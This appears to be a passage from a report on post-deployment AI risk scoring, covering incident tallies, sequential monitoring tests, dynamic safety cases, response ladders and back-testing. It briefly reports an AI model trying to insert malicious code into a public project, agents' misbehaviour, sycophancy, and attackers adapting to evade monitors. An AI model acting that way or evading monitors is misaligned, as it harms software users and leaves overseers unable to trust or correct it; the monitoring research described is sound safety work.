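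A test result also applies only to the version tested. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, this is weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions were equally able, the later one would still have at least three more successes nearly one time in five. But a real improvement is likely, because the later version also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system, which no earlier model had done.

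Forecasts need revising too. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Task length would multiply by about 2.8 in a year at the first rate and by nearly six at the second. A score that included this forecast would therefore have risen sharply even if the developer had changed nothing.

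### Obstacles to monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, the American standards agency, catalogues the obstacles to such monitoring. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The catalogue is good evidence of what practitioners struggle with, but it does not measure how much danger goes undetected because of each obstacle.

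Privacy is one obstacle. Conversations and activity logs contain personal data that a company may not be allowed to share, so some monitoring tools report only summaries. If a summary of Model A's use leaves out any category with fewer than 1,000 conversations a day to prevent people from being identified, it would omit the 10 attack requests that succeed each day.

Developers and deployers (the organisations that build the model into their products) also each hold only part of the evidence. With Model A's payroll agent, the developer might see an ordinary-looking instruction to pay an invoice, and only the customer would later learn that the invoice was fraudulent. But the customer can't see that the same trick has worked on ten other companies. Rao and colleagues found no mature system for passing such information between developers and deployers, and companies have little incentive to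 report incidents unless a law compels them. A developer could write reporting into its contracts, for example by requiring customers to send the number and type of incidents each week without the conversations themselves.

Even complete logs may not show whether harm occurred. A request to scan a network for weaknesses could come from its owner or from a thief, and finding out which may be slow, expensive or impossible. Public incident counts depend heavily on news coverage, and each database has its own criteria, so a rise may reflect more reporting rather than more harm. Some harms are spread so thinly over thousands of people that no single case looks like an incident.

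Workshop participants also said the plan for responding to an anomaly was unclear. Monitoring is expensive, and much of the money is wasted if nobody has decided what to do with the results.

### Updating the score after new incidents

Suppose Model A's developer records 2 serious incidents in the first 10 weeks after release, an average of 0.2 a week. The developer has decided in advance that a true rate above 0.4 a week would be unacceptable. In the next 4 weeks, it records 5 more incidents.

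Taken alone, the new incidents suggest a rate of 1.25 a week, but four weeks is a short period and bad luck may explain part of the rise. Bayesian updating combines the new evidence with the old. A common version for counting events is the gamma-Poisson model. The Poisson part assumes that incidents happen independently of one another at a steady average rate. The gamma part describes how plausible each possible value of that rate is. It has two settings, which work like a tally of incidents and a tally of weeks, so the developer can update it by addition:

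$$2 \text{ in } 10 \text{ weeks} \;\rightarrow\; (2+5) \text{ in } (10+4) \text{ weeks} = 7 \text{ in } 14 \text{ weeks}$$

The mean is now 0.5 a week. The developer also wants to know how likely it is that the true rate exceeds its limit. With a tally of $a$ incidents in $b$ weeks, the probability that the rate is above $r$ is

$$P(\text{rate} > r) = \sum_{k=0}^{a-1} e^{-rb}\,\frac{(rb)^k}{k!}$$

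After 10 weeks, $a$ is 2 and $rb$ is $0.4 \times 10 = 4$, so the probability is $e^{-4}(1+4)$, or about 9%. After 14 weeks, $a$ is 7 and $rb$ is 5.6, so the probability is about 67%. The developer can't be sure that Model A has become too dangerous, but this is now about twice as likely as not.

The answer depends heavily on how the developer counts the evidence:

| Treatment of the evidence | Tally | Mean per week | Chance that the rate exceeds 0.4 |
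|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate incidents | 7 in 14 weeks | 0.50 | 67% |
| One attacker caused all five, counted once | 3 in 14 weeks | 0.21 | 8% |
| Three of the five have not yet come to light | 4 in 14 weeks | 0.29 | 19% |
| Earlier evidence gets half weight | 6 in 9 weeks | 0.67 | 84% |

If one attacker caused all five incidents, they are not independent, and counting each one separately overstates how much the developer has learned about the rate of new attacks. Counting them as one could understate the harm, so the developer should record the damage separately. Late discovery makes the most recent weeks look safer than they were. If a developer knows that incidents usually take a month to discover, it should treat a month that has just ended with few reports as weak evidence of safety.

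The size of the starting tally also affects how far the score moves. Tallies of 2 incidents in 10 weeks and 20 in 100 both have a mean of 0.2 a week, but with the larger one, five incidents in the next four weeks would raise the mean only to 0.24, and the chance of a rate above 0.4 would stay below 1%. Before release the developer has no record for the model and must choose a starting tally by judgement. It could make the score almost impossible to move by choosing a tally that represents years of evidence it doesn't have.

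Growth in users calls for a different correction. If Model A's traffic doubled just before the last 4 weeks, those weeks contain as much use as 8 earlier ones, and the tally becomes 7 incidents in 18 weeks' worth of the old traffic. That lowers the rate to 0.39 incidents a week, so the evidence that the model itself has become more dangerous is weaker. But at the new traffic, the developer should expect about 0.78 incidents a week. The developer needs the lower rate to find out whether something is wrong with the model, and the higher rate to decide whether the total harm is tolerable.

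#### Discounting old evidence

Ten safe weeks are weaker evidence once the system has changed. The developer can allow for this by multiplying the old counts of incidents and weeks by a weight between 0 and 1. With a weight of one half, 2 incidents in 10 weeks become 1 in 5. The mean is still 0.2 incidents per week, but the developer is less certain of it, and the chance of a rate above 0.4 rises from 9% to 14% before any new incident. After the five new incidents, it rises to 84% (last row of the table).

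No formula determines the right weight for old evidence after a change. A small change to a filter might justify 0.9, and connecting the model to a terminal might justify 0.2 or less. The developer can also steadily reduce the weight of old evidence to allow for changes it hasn't noticed, such as attackers learning new methods. Multiplying the tally by 0.95 every week halves that weight in about three months.

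Discounting can also hide a bad record. Suppose the developer releases an update after the five incidents and halves the whole tally, from 7 in 14 weeks to 3.5 in 7. After four more weeks without incidents, the mean is 0.32, compared with 0.39 if the old evidence had kept its full weight. A company that updated its model every month could quickly reduce the effect of past incidents on its score. Developers should therefore discount bad evidence only if tests show that the update fixed the fault.

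### Checking every day without false alarms

Incidents are rare, so the developer also watches quantities that it can measure daily, such as the share of its own trial attacks that get past the safeguards. It then faces the same problem as a developer that retests a model until it passes. An ordinary significance test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps to that rate if the developer uses it once, on an amount of data chosen in advance. If the developer tests each day's data separately and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

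$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 79\%$$

Pooling all the data so far makes successive checks overlap, so false alarms build up more slowly, but they still build up. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) showed this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, using simulated data whose true average never changed. An ordinary test set to a 10% false-alarm rate kept to that rate when they checked once, but soon exceeded it when they kept checking as data arrived. Dividing the permitted 10% among all the checks would keep false alarms down, but it would make the test slow to detect a real change.

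Their alternative is a test that stays valid however often someone looks and whenever they decide to stop. It calculates a cautious upper estimate of the model's original error rate and a cautious lower estimate of its current one, and raises an alarm when

$$\text{lower estimate now} > \text{upper estimate at release} + \text{tolerance}$$

The tolerance prevents alarms about changes too small to matter. If Model A's safeguards failed on at most 1.3% of trial attacks at release and the tolerance is 1 percentage point, the alarm sounds once the developer can be confident that the failure rate now exceeds 2.3%.

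Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, explain tests of this kind through betting. Imagine someone who starts with one dollar and bets that the model has got worse, at odds that are fair if it hasn't. A bettor who grows rich is evidence that something has changed. For Model A, the bettor could challenge the claim that safeguards fail on at most 2% of attacks by betting on 4%. Each failure then doubles the bettor's money, and each attack that the safeguards stop multiplies it by 0.96/0.98, a loss of about 2%. If the true failure rate is 2%, the money on average stays the same:

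$$0.02 \times 2 + 0.98 \times \frac{0.96}{0.98} = 1$$

In a game like this, the chance that the money ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1 in 100. So if the developer raises an alarm only at 100 dollars, the chance that it ever raises a false one is at most 1%, even if it checks every hour for years.

If the true failure rate rises to 4%, reaching 100 dollars takes about 580 trial attacks on average. At 100 trials a day, the alarm comes after about six days. Until then, 40 real attack requests succeed each day, above the developer's action level of 30, for a total of about 230. If the failure rate jumps to 10%, about 90 trials are enough. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* also finds that smaller increases in harm take longer to detect. The developer could act sooner by sounding the alarm at 20 dollars, which takes about 380 trials at a 4% failure rate, but this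 raises the permitted chance of a false alarm to 5%.

#### How fast are the newer tests?

Prinster and colleagues compared their method, WATCH, with an earlier test by Podkopaev and Ramdas on medical-spending data, after changing the relationship that the model had learned. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, WATCH detected the change after about 116 observations and the earlier test after about 537. WATCH can also adapt to mild changes in the mix of cases without raising an alarm. Prinster and colleagues later corrected their theory, which had omitted a necessary assumption, and say the experiments were unaffected.

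A hospital or an insurer eventually learns whether a prediction was right, but a chatbot's developer often has to pay someone to read the answer to find out. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reduce that cost by having another AI model judge most of the answers and using a few human judgements to correct its systematic errors. They tested this on a small language model that answered questions, with 1 human label and 15 machine labels at each step. From step 200, they introduced questions that the language model could not answer. The language model's average error since the start passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 for the 2021 method.

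That is a modest gain, and the alarm still came about 300 steps after the questions changed. Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole period, because the good early answers offset the bad recent ones. A developer that expects sudden changes should also run tests that restart at regular intervals.

Attackers can also adapt to an alarm, which restricts the harm they can do but doesn't prevent all of it. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves a limit on the extra failures an attacker can cause before this kind of test raises an alarm. The limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so for a patient attacker it is about ten times higher over a hundred times as many tasks.

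### Safety cases that reopen

When a model's risk score rises, the developer can use a safety case to find which of its reasons for releasing the model has failed, because a safety case sets out the claims behind the release decision and the evidence for each. The score alone doesn't show this. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why traditional safety cases suit AI poorly. An aircraft's safety case changes little after the authorities certify a fixed design, but AI models change through retraining and new tools, and suppliers may update them without telling the organisations that depend on them.

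Lee and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal by Cârlan and colleagues for dynamic safety cases, which tie claims to live measurements called safety performance indicators. UL 4600, an earlier standard for self-driving cars, requires such indicators to reveal when a safety claim may no longer hold, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024). The same paper notes that the early research on dynamic safety cases did not explain how to define the monitors or how to respond when one found a violation.

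Model A's safety case might tie four claims to indicators:

| Claim | Live indicator | The claim reopens when |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards stop at least 98% of attack requests | Daily trial attacks | The betting test reaches 100 dollars |
| Serious incidents stay at or below 0.4 a week | Incident tally | The chance of a higher rate reaches 20% |
| Model A can't break into a hardened network | Repeated tests with current tools | One attempt succeeds |
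| No customer has connected it to a terminal | Records of tool permissions | A terminal connection appears |

When a claim reopens, the developer has to repair the argument or stop relying on it. A reopened claim can also affect other claims whose own indicators look fine. For example, the 98% pass mark assumed that an attack request that gets past the safeguards rarely leads to a major attack. If Model A breaks into a hardened network, that assumption may fail, and the safeguards might have to stop 99.7% of attack requests. A screen of separate indicators would give no warning, because the daily trials would still show 98%, whereas a written argument links the claim about the safeguards to the claim about what the model can do.

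*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes software that connects each monitor to a particular claim, so that the monitor's results strengthen, weaken or reopen that claim. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) adds that a safety argument should specify in advance which changes or observations require restriction or new tests. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), findings from use can similarly send a system back to an earlier phase of assessment.

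Most working examples so far come from narrower systems. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, cites SMIRK, an automotive system whose safety case includes a monitor for inputs unlike its training data, and a programme that monitors medical-imaging AI across several healthcare facilities. A general-purpose model can fail in many more ways, and a dynamic safety case can reopen only the claims written into it. For example, in April 2025, a safety case for GPT-4o based on OpenAI's release tests would have contained no indicator for sycophancy.

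An indicator can also break. If three claims depend on the same log and the log stops recording, all three may still appear to hold. The developer should treat missing data as a reason to reopen a claim.

### A ladder of responses

The developer can prepare several responses and attach an action level to each. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes most of the necessary measures, including filters, identity checks for users, different levels of access, limits on a model's tools, and interventions proportionate to the concern. The hypothetical ladder below sets the responses for Model A according to the chance that its true incident rate exceeds 0.4 a week.

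| Action level | Response | Who starts it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Investigate: read the logs, confirm the incidents and rerun tests | Safety staff |
| 30% | Tighten filters | Software, with review by staff |
| 45% | Limit the number of requests per account, or remove risky tools | Software, with review by staff |
| 60% | Restrict access to verified users | A named manager |
| 80% | Roll back to an earlier version | A named manager |
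| 95% | Suspend the model | A senior officer |

The developer carries on as usual at a score of 9%. A score of 67% has passed four levels, so the developer allows only verified users access while continuing the investigation and the milder measures.

The developer can derive each level from the costs. Suppose Model A's rate really is too high, and restricting access would prevent another 2.5 million dollars of harm a week beyond what the milder measures prevent. If the restriction costs legitimate users 1.5 million a week, it is worth imposing when the chance of a high rate is above

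$$\frac{1.5}{2.5} = 60\%$$

Low risk levels should therefore trigger responses that require few resources, since the developer is still unsure that anything is wrong. OpenAI responded at this stage in August 2026, expanding its tests of Astra's safeguards because it could no longer rule out the Critical level.

When developers know the cause of a rise, they should choose the response that fits it, even if that means departing from the ladder's order. If the incidents began with an update, a rollback may be the best first step. But if they come from a new jailbreak, the previous version may have the same weakness and lack recent repairs. Rollbacks can also be slow. OpenAI took about 24 hours to return to the earlier version of GPT-4o, so it changed the system prompt first.

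One very severe incident should also trigger a response, whatever the tally. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) quotes NIST's advice that development and deployment should "cease in a safe manner" when severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present. If Model A helped someone shut down a power grid, the developer should suspend it without waiting for a second case. None of these steps works on copies of a model whose weights the developer has published.

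#### Which steps can be automatic?

Software can safely take steps that affect little and are easy to undo, such as stopping one answer or slowing one account. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested a simple monitor that could trigger such steps. A second model scores the text for safety as the first model writes it, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score falls below a fixed threshold. To keep false alarms below a chosen rate, they set the threshold using examples with known answers. After an alarm, the software can stop the answer, ask a stronger model to check it or call a person.

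On mathematical problems, this monitor flagged wrong answers about halfway through. More complex sequential tests caught more of them at some settings, but later. The scoring model mattered more than the choice of test. The monitor caught nearly all harmful answers in one dataset with a scorer trained for the task, but fewer than 80% in another dataset with a general-purpose scorer. An automatic step that relies on a poor scorer will consistently let harmful answers through.

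Broad steps need a person's approval, partly because attackers could exploit automatic ones. If 500 misuse reports were enough to suspend Model A automatically, a competitor or a criminal could send 500 false ones. But requiring approval can turn the ladder into an advisory review, since a busy or reluctant manager may not decide. A deadline prevents this. When the score passes 60%, the manager might have 24 hours to confirm the evidence or record why it is wrong. If the manager does neither, the restriction takes effect.

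#### When should a restriction end?

Suppose the developer lifts the restriction as soon as the chance falls back below 60%. After two quiet weeks the tally is 7 in 16, the chance is 54%, and everyone regains access. One incident the following week makes the tally 8 in 17 and raises the chance to 63%, so the restriction returns. Customers can't plan around a service that changes this often, and attackers get another opportunity each time the restriction lifts.

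Setting a lower level for lifting the restriction than for imposing it avoids this. If the developer waits until the chance is below 20%, it needs nine quiet weeks, and one unlucky week soon afterwards won't bring the restriction back. Engineers call the gap between the two levels hysteresis, and thermostats use it to avoid switching the heating on and off repeatedly.

Weeks without incidents under a restriction are weak evidence, however, because the restriction itself may have prevented incidents. If verified users account for a tenth of Model A's traffic, each such week provides at most a tenth of a week's evidence about the unrestricted model, so nine weeks' worth would take about 90 weeks to gather. The practical way to lift the restriction sooner is to find and repair the fault, then send the model back through the gate. The developer can then restore access in stages.

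#### What does sudden withdrawal cost?

Suspending a model stops its useful work along with the harm. If 1% of Model A's 10 million daily requests are for work that can't wait, such as a hospital's discharge letters or a bank's fraud checks, a suspension disrupts 100,000 urgent tasks a day. An agent that stops partway through a job can leave a database half updated or a payment duplicated. Security teams may lose a defensive tool while attackers keep theirs.

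Suspending a model may also push its users to one with weaker safeguards. Suppose attackers send Model A 1,000 requests a day and 60 succeed. If the developer suspends Model A and all the attackers switch to a rival that stops only 90% of their requests, 100 a day will succeed. The suspension would then have increased the number of successful attacks, though it might still be right if Model A's answers were much more dangerous than the rival's.

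These costs are a reason to prepare for a suspension, so that the developer doesn't hesitate when it needs one. It can keep an earlier version ready to run, let agents finish or safely undo their current tasks, and give critical customers a short period with limited functions. Customers can practise working without the model. The developer should also account for withdrawal costs when it first sets the action levels, because everyone who would lose money from a suspension has a reason to exaggerate those costs once it is imminent.

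## How can anyone check that a risk score is right?

After five incidents in four weeks, Model A's developer estimated a 67% chance that the model's incident rate was too high. No single later event can prove that estimate wrong, because a 67% chance allows for both outcomes. To check a score, people need many forecasts and a record of what happened after each one.

### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated if events to which it gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. The Brier score is a common measure of how accurate a set of such forecasts was. It averages the squared gap between each forecast $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

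$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - o_i)^2$$

A forecast of 20% adds 0.64 to the sum if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't, so lower is better. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, gives reference scores of 0 for a perfect forecaster and 0.25 for one who always says 50%.

Suppose 100 organisations use Model A, and three methods each estimate the chance that an organisation will have a serious incident within a year.

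| Use of Model A | Organisations with an incident | Accurate method | Method that is five times too low | Method that treats everyone alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 chatbots | 2 | 5% | 1% | 22% |
| 40 support agents | 8 | 20% | 4% | 22% |
| 20 payroll agents | 12 | 60% | 12% | 22% |
| **Brier score** | | 0.131 | 0.188 | 0.172 |

The method that is five times too low still ranks the uses correctly, so the developer could use it to decide which customers to inspect first. But if the developer restricted customers only when their estimate reached 50%, it would restrict no one, although 12 of the 20 payroll agents had an incident. The method that gives every customer the same estimate is calibrated, since its estimate matches the overall rate of 22 incidents among 100 organisations, and it has the better Brier score, but it can't be used to distinguish payroll agents from chatbots. Once the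 results are in, the developer can correct the low estimates by multiplying them by five, but multiplying the uniform estimates would still leave them all the same.

Some published risk scores can't be tested for calibration because they aren't probabilities. Muhammad and colleagues' CORTEX formula, for example, gives prompt injection in a chatbot a score of 0.76. Comparing such scores with outcomes could only show whether the formula ranks systems in the right order.

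### How bank supervisors test a risk model

Each day, a bank that uses its own risk model estimates an amount that its trading losses should exceed on only 1 day in 100. Back-testing compares these estimates with actual results. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, tells supervisors in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) to count the exceptions, or days in the past 250 when the loss was larger than the estimate. An accurate model has an average of 2.5 exceptions per 250 days.

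| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Capital multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 3.40 to 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 |

The multiplier determines how much capital the bank must hold. If its risk measure is 100 million dollars, it needs 300 million in the green zone, 340 million after five exceptions and 400 million after ten. In the yellow zone the requirement generally rises unless the bank can show that its model is sound, so the supervisor doesn't have to prove it is faulty. In the red zone the increase is automatic except in extraordinary circumstances.

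The Committee chose three zones because no single cut-off separates good models from bad ones. It calculated the error probabilities by comparing an accurate model with models whose estimates cover the day's loss on only 98% or 97% of days.

| Exceptions needed to reject a model | Accurate model wrongly rejected | 98% model wrongly accepted | 97% model wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
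| 7 | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% |

With a cut-off of five exceptions, about one in nine accurate models fails each year by chance, and 44% of models that produce twice the promised number still pass. These error rates are high for a test with 250 results, but the Committee accepted them because it thought an imperfect rule was better than pure judgement.

The current version of the standard, the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, calls the yellow zone amber and uses multipliers from 1.50 to 2.00. It also has two rules that would suit AI. A day with missing data counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its record by losing data. A trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year must replace its own model with a standard method. Similarly, an AI developer whose score failed its back-test could have to follow default restrictions set by someone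 else.

#### What carries over to AI

Model A's developer could back-test its daily trial attacks this way. Each morning it would state a number that the day's successful attacks should exceed on only 1 day in 100, and an outsider would count the exceptions. The zones and the burden of proof could work much as they do for banks.

Banks also calculate both their actual results and the results they would have had if they had kept the previous day's positions. Comparing the two helps them tell a faulty model from a day of unusual trading. The developer could likewise compare its score with the actual number of incidents and with an estimate of how many there would have been if traffic and tools had not changed.

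Serious incidents are much harder to back-test. A bank knows its profit or loss by the evening, whereas OpenAI took months to discover some of its agents' misbehaviour. A developer that made one forecast a week would need almost five years to collect 250 results, and by then Model A would have changed many times. The error probabilities also assume that exceptions are independent, but one market upheaval can cause several exceptions in a row, and one new jailbreak could do the same. A bank that passes has still shown little about the far rarer losses that could ruin it, because the test only covers losses expected two or three times a year.

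### Precursors to nuclear accidents

Reactor accidents are too rare to measure a plant's risk by counting them, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tracks more common events that could lead to one. Plant operators report a set of indicators every quarter, and the NRC gives each a colour, from green through white and yellow to red. A plant moves from green to white if it has more than 3 unplanned shutdowns in roughly a year of operation, to yellow above 6, and to red above 25. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), about 95% of plants were within the green limit when the agency set it. The yellow and red limits come from accident models, and correspond to increases of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 in the yearly chance of core damage.

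The NRC checked the indicators against 17 plants it had already rated. The indicators generally distinguished poor plants from superior ones but were worse at identifying average ones, and some poor plants had design problems that no indicator covered. Because the ratings were the regulator's own opinion, this is weaker evidence than a test against accidents would be. The agency relies on inspectors to find what the indicators miss.

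The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission also analyses near misses one at a time. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists ten precursors in 2024, a year with 165 event reports. Failed equipment counts as a precursor if it raises the probability of core damage by at least 1 in a million. Two of the 74 precursors in the past decade accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Those two carried, on average, about 67 times as much risk as the others, so a count of near misses would have been a poor guide to the danger.

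### The limit for rare catastrophes

Suppose a score gives Model A a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of causing a catastrophe, and a critic thinks the true figure is 1 in 100. Ten years pass without one. The chance of ten quiet years under each view is

$$0.9999^{10} \approx 0.999 \ \text{(score)}, \qquad 0.99^{10} \approx 0.904 \ \text{(critic)}$$

A decade without a catastrophe is only about 1.1 times as likely if the score is right as it is if the critic is right. Someone who started out thinking the two views equally plausible would now put the chance that the score is right at 52%. It would take about 300 years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favour the score by 20 to 1. A catastrophe within the ten years would be about 96 times as likely if the critic is right, so it would nearly settle the argument, but too late to be useful.

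The Brier score doesn't help either. In a year without an incident, the critic's forecast adds 0.0001 to the sum and the risk score's forecast adds almost nothing, so a hundredfold disagreement about the risk barely changes the result.

Pooling data from similar models would shorten the wait. Thirty models observed for ten years provide the 300 model-years, but only if they fail independently and the risk stays constant. Models trained in similar ways may share a flaw, and ten years without a catastrophe from weak models is little evidence about strong ones. For risks this rare, both the score and the critic's figure depend on arguments about how a catastrophe might happen, and the record can't show which is right.

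A good record on easier questions may not show that someone's risk estimates are reliable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that people who are well calibrated on short-term, precise questions may be poorly calibrated on long-term, vague ones. Some evidence for this comes from a 2022 tournament that collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate forecasts. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks to humanity, so a developer can't yet use it to decide whose estimate of a catastrophe to trust. The results do support combining estimates, because the group's median forecast was considerably more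 accurate than a typical individual's.

### What people can check instead

Near misses are one source of evidence. In the British incident of July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and the maintainer refused it. Analysts using nuclear-style methods would estimate how likely serious harm was at that point. If 1 maintainer in 20 would have accepted the code, and accepted code of this kind had a 1 in 10 chance of causing serious harm, the event would count as 1/200 of a serious accident. Nuclear engineers have detailed plant models for such calculations. AI developers would at first have to guess the probabilities, but researchers could measure some of them, for instance by testing how often reviewers accept bad code.

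People can also check the intermediate steps of a risk model, such as the factors that Murray and colleagues multiply. Suppose a model assumes 200 attacks a year and a success rate of 8%, but police records later show that 30 of 200 attacks succeeded. The true rate is probably nearer 15%, so the estimated harm is too low, even if nobody can check the damage figures. Checking each factor can also expose errors that cancel out in the total, such as too many attackers and too low a success rate.

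#### Forecasting a test before running it

People who use a good risk model should be able to predict the results of tests that bear on it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a trial of whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory. The trial gave 153 people eight weeks for tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group had only the internet, and the other also had language models from mid-2025.

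| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Completed all three main tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters expected the models to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off. Only about nine people succeeded, so the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit, and later models may help more. The trial is still a useful correction to those that grade written plans, such as Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4.

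Experts have also erred in the other direction. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts when AI would match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. Most expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. The experts' median estimate of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI reached that level. A dynamic score based on their answers should therefore have risen fivefold years before most of them expected it to.

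Together, the two studies suggest that experts underestimated how well AI would do on tests and overestimated how much it would help a novice in the lab. A risk model that multiplies such estimates could produce a plausible total from two large errors. The remedy is to record forecasts of each step and score them later. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes this possible on a larger scale. For each risk, its 272 experts estimated the probability of five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. By about 2031, others should be able to compare many of those estimates with what happened.

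### How reliable are the inputs?

#### Disagreement between raters

Many scores depend on people or AI models judging how harmful an answer is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI answers about mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the answers. The rest came from disagreement and measurement error, and the experts disagreed most about the items with the highest stakes.

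The experts disagreed systematically because they followed different clinical approaches. A larger panel would therefore mostly measure which approach was more common among its members, and a developer could change its score by changing the panel. If the disagreement had been random, averaging about 11 experts per answer would have raised the 27% to 80%.

AI judges are cheaper but have a similar weakness. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) measured agreement between AI judges on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The judges reached 0.48 for overall risk, and researchers often distrust data below 0.67. Agreement was 0.53 to 0.71 on categories with recognisable wording, such as doses, but lower on those that needed clinical judgement, at 0.31 for overconfident claims and 0.19 for high-risk medicines. *Toward AI epidemiology*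 (2025) proposes comparing an AI judge with human experts in each field before using its scores in any decision. It advises against demanding closer agreement than the experts reach among themselves.

Some faults in expert estimates are visible without outcome data. In their ransomware study, Murray and colleagues found one expert who gave the same estimates for AI that could solve easy tasks and AI that could solve hard ones. Another apparently overlooked the starting value and gave a figure three times lower. Before calculating a score, an organiser can look for such answers and ask the experts to reconsider them.

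#### Incidents that nobody reports

The public databases behind CORTEX and similar scores contain only what someone has published or volunteered, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' financial disclosures, acknowledges that its media-based data miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. A developer that gets heavy press coverage may therefore look riskier than an obscure one with the same record.

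The databases also differ in what they count. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near harms, while the OECD's monitor starts from clusters of news articles about the same event, and a cluster doesn't always correspond to one incident. People make many of the classifications by hand. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found three entries that might not qualify as AI incidents under some definitions, and recommends regular audits of the databases.

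Two incomplete lists can give a rough idea of what both have missed. Suppose one database has 60 incidents from a given month, another has 50, and 30 appear in both. The second list has caught half of the incidents on the first. If it catches the same share of all incidents, the total is

$$\frac{60 \times 50}{30} = 100$$

The two lists contain 80 different incidents, so about 20 are missing from both. The real gap is probably larger, because this method assumes that incidents get onto each list independently. Both of these databases depend on the news, so an incident that no journalist hears about is likely to be missing from both. Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of AI incidents that go unreported.

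### When a score has consequences

If a risk score can restrict a product, the product's developer has a reason to lower the score without reducing the risk. The developer could tune the model to the tests behind the score or reclassify incidents. For example, if Model A's developer decides that one attacker caused all five recent incidents, the chance of an excessive rate drops from 67% to 8%. That decision may be correct, but the developer would be tempted to make it even if it were wrong.

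A developer can also lower a risk score based on confirmed cases by reviewing fewer conversations. Suppose 10 attack requests succeed each day and staff review enough conversations to find 2 of them. If the company cuts reviews by three-quarters, staff find one every two days. The score falls by three-quarters while the harm stays the same. An ordinary budget cut would have this effect even if nobody intended it.

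Some in the nuclear industry warned the NRC that counting manual shutdowns in its indicators could discourage operators from shutting down a reactor when they should. The agency tried a replacement indicator for six months, found that it would probably miss some shutdowns, and kept the original. An AI score that counted rollbacks and suspensions against a developer would similarly tempt the developer to delay them. Counting the incidents and leaving the developer's responses out of the score is safer.

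#### Countermeasures

Hidden tests make tuning harder if an outside body writes them and replaces them regularly. The gap between results on old and new tests of similar difficulty indicates how much tuning has occurred, and the score should use the new result. Changing the tests makes results harder to compare over time, so testers should run both the old and new sets on the same model at each change.

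To check doubtful classifications, an outsider can classify the incident records without seeing the developer's answers, then recalculate the score. If the developer gets 8% and the outsider gets 67%, they disagree about whether one attacker caused the incidents, which further investigation might settle. The NRC's *ROP Framework* includes inspections to verify the figures that nuclear plant operators report.

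Recalculating a risk score can't reveal incidents that the developer never recorded. To estimate what share of incidents the developer catches, an outsider could plant staged ones among the real conversations. If staff find 20 of 50 staged incidents, they are catching about 40%, so 8 real incidents on record suggest a true total of about 20. That total will be too low if the staged incidents are easier to spot than the real ones.

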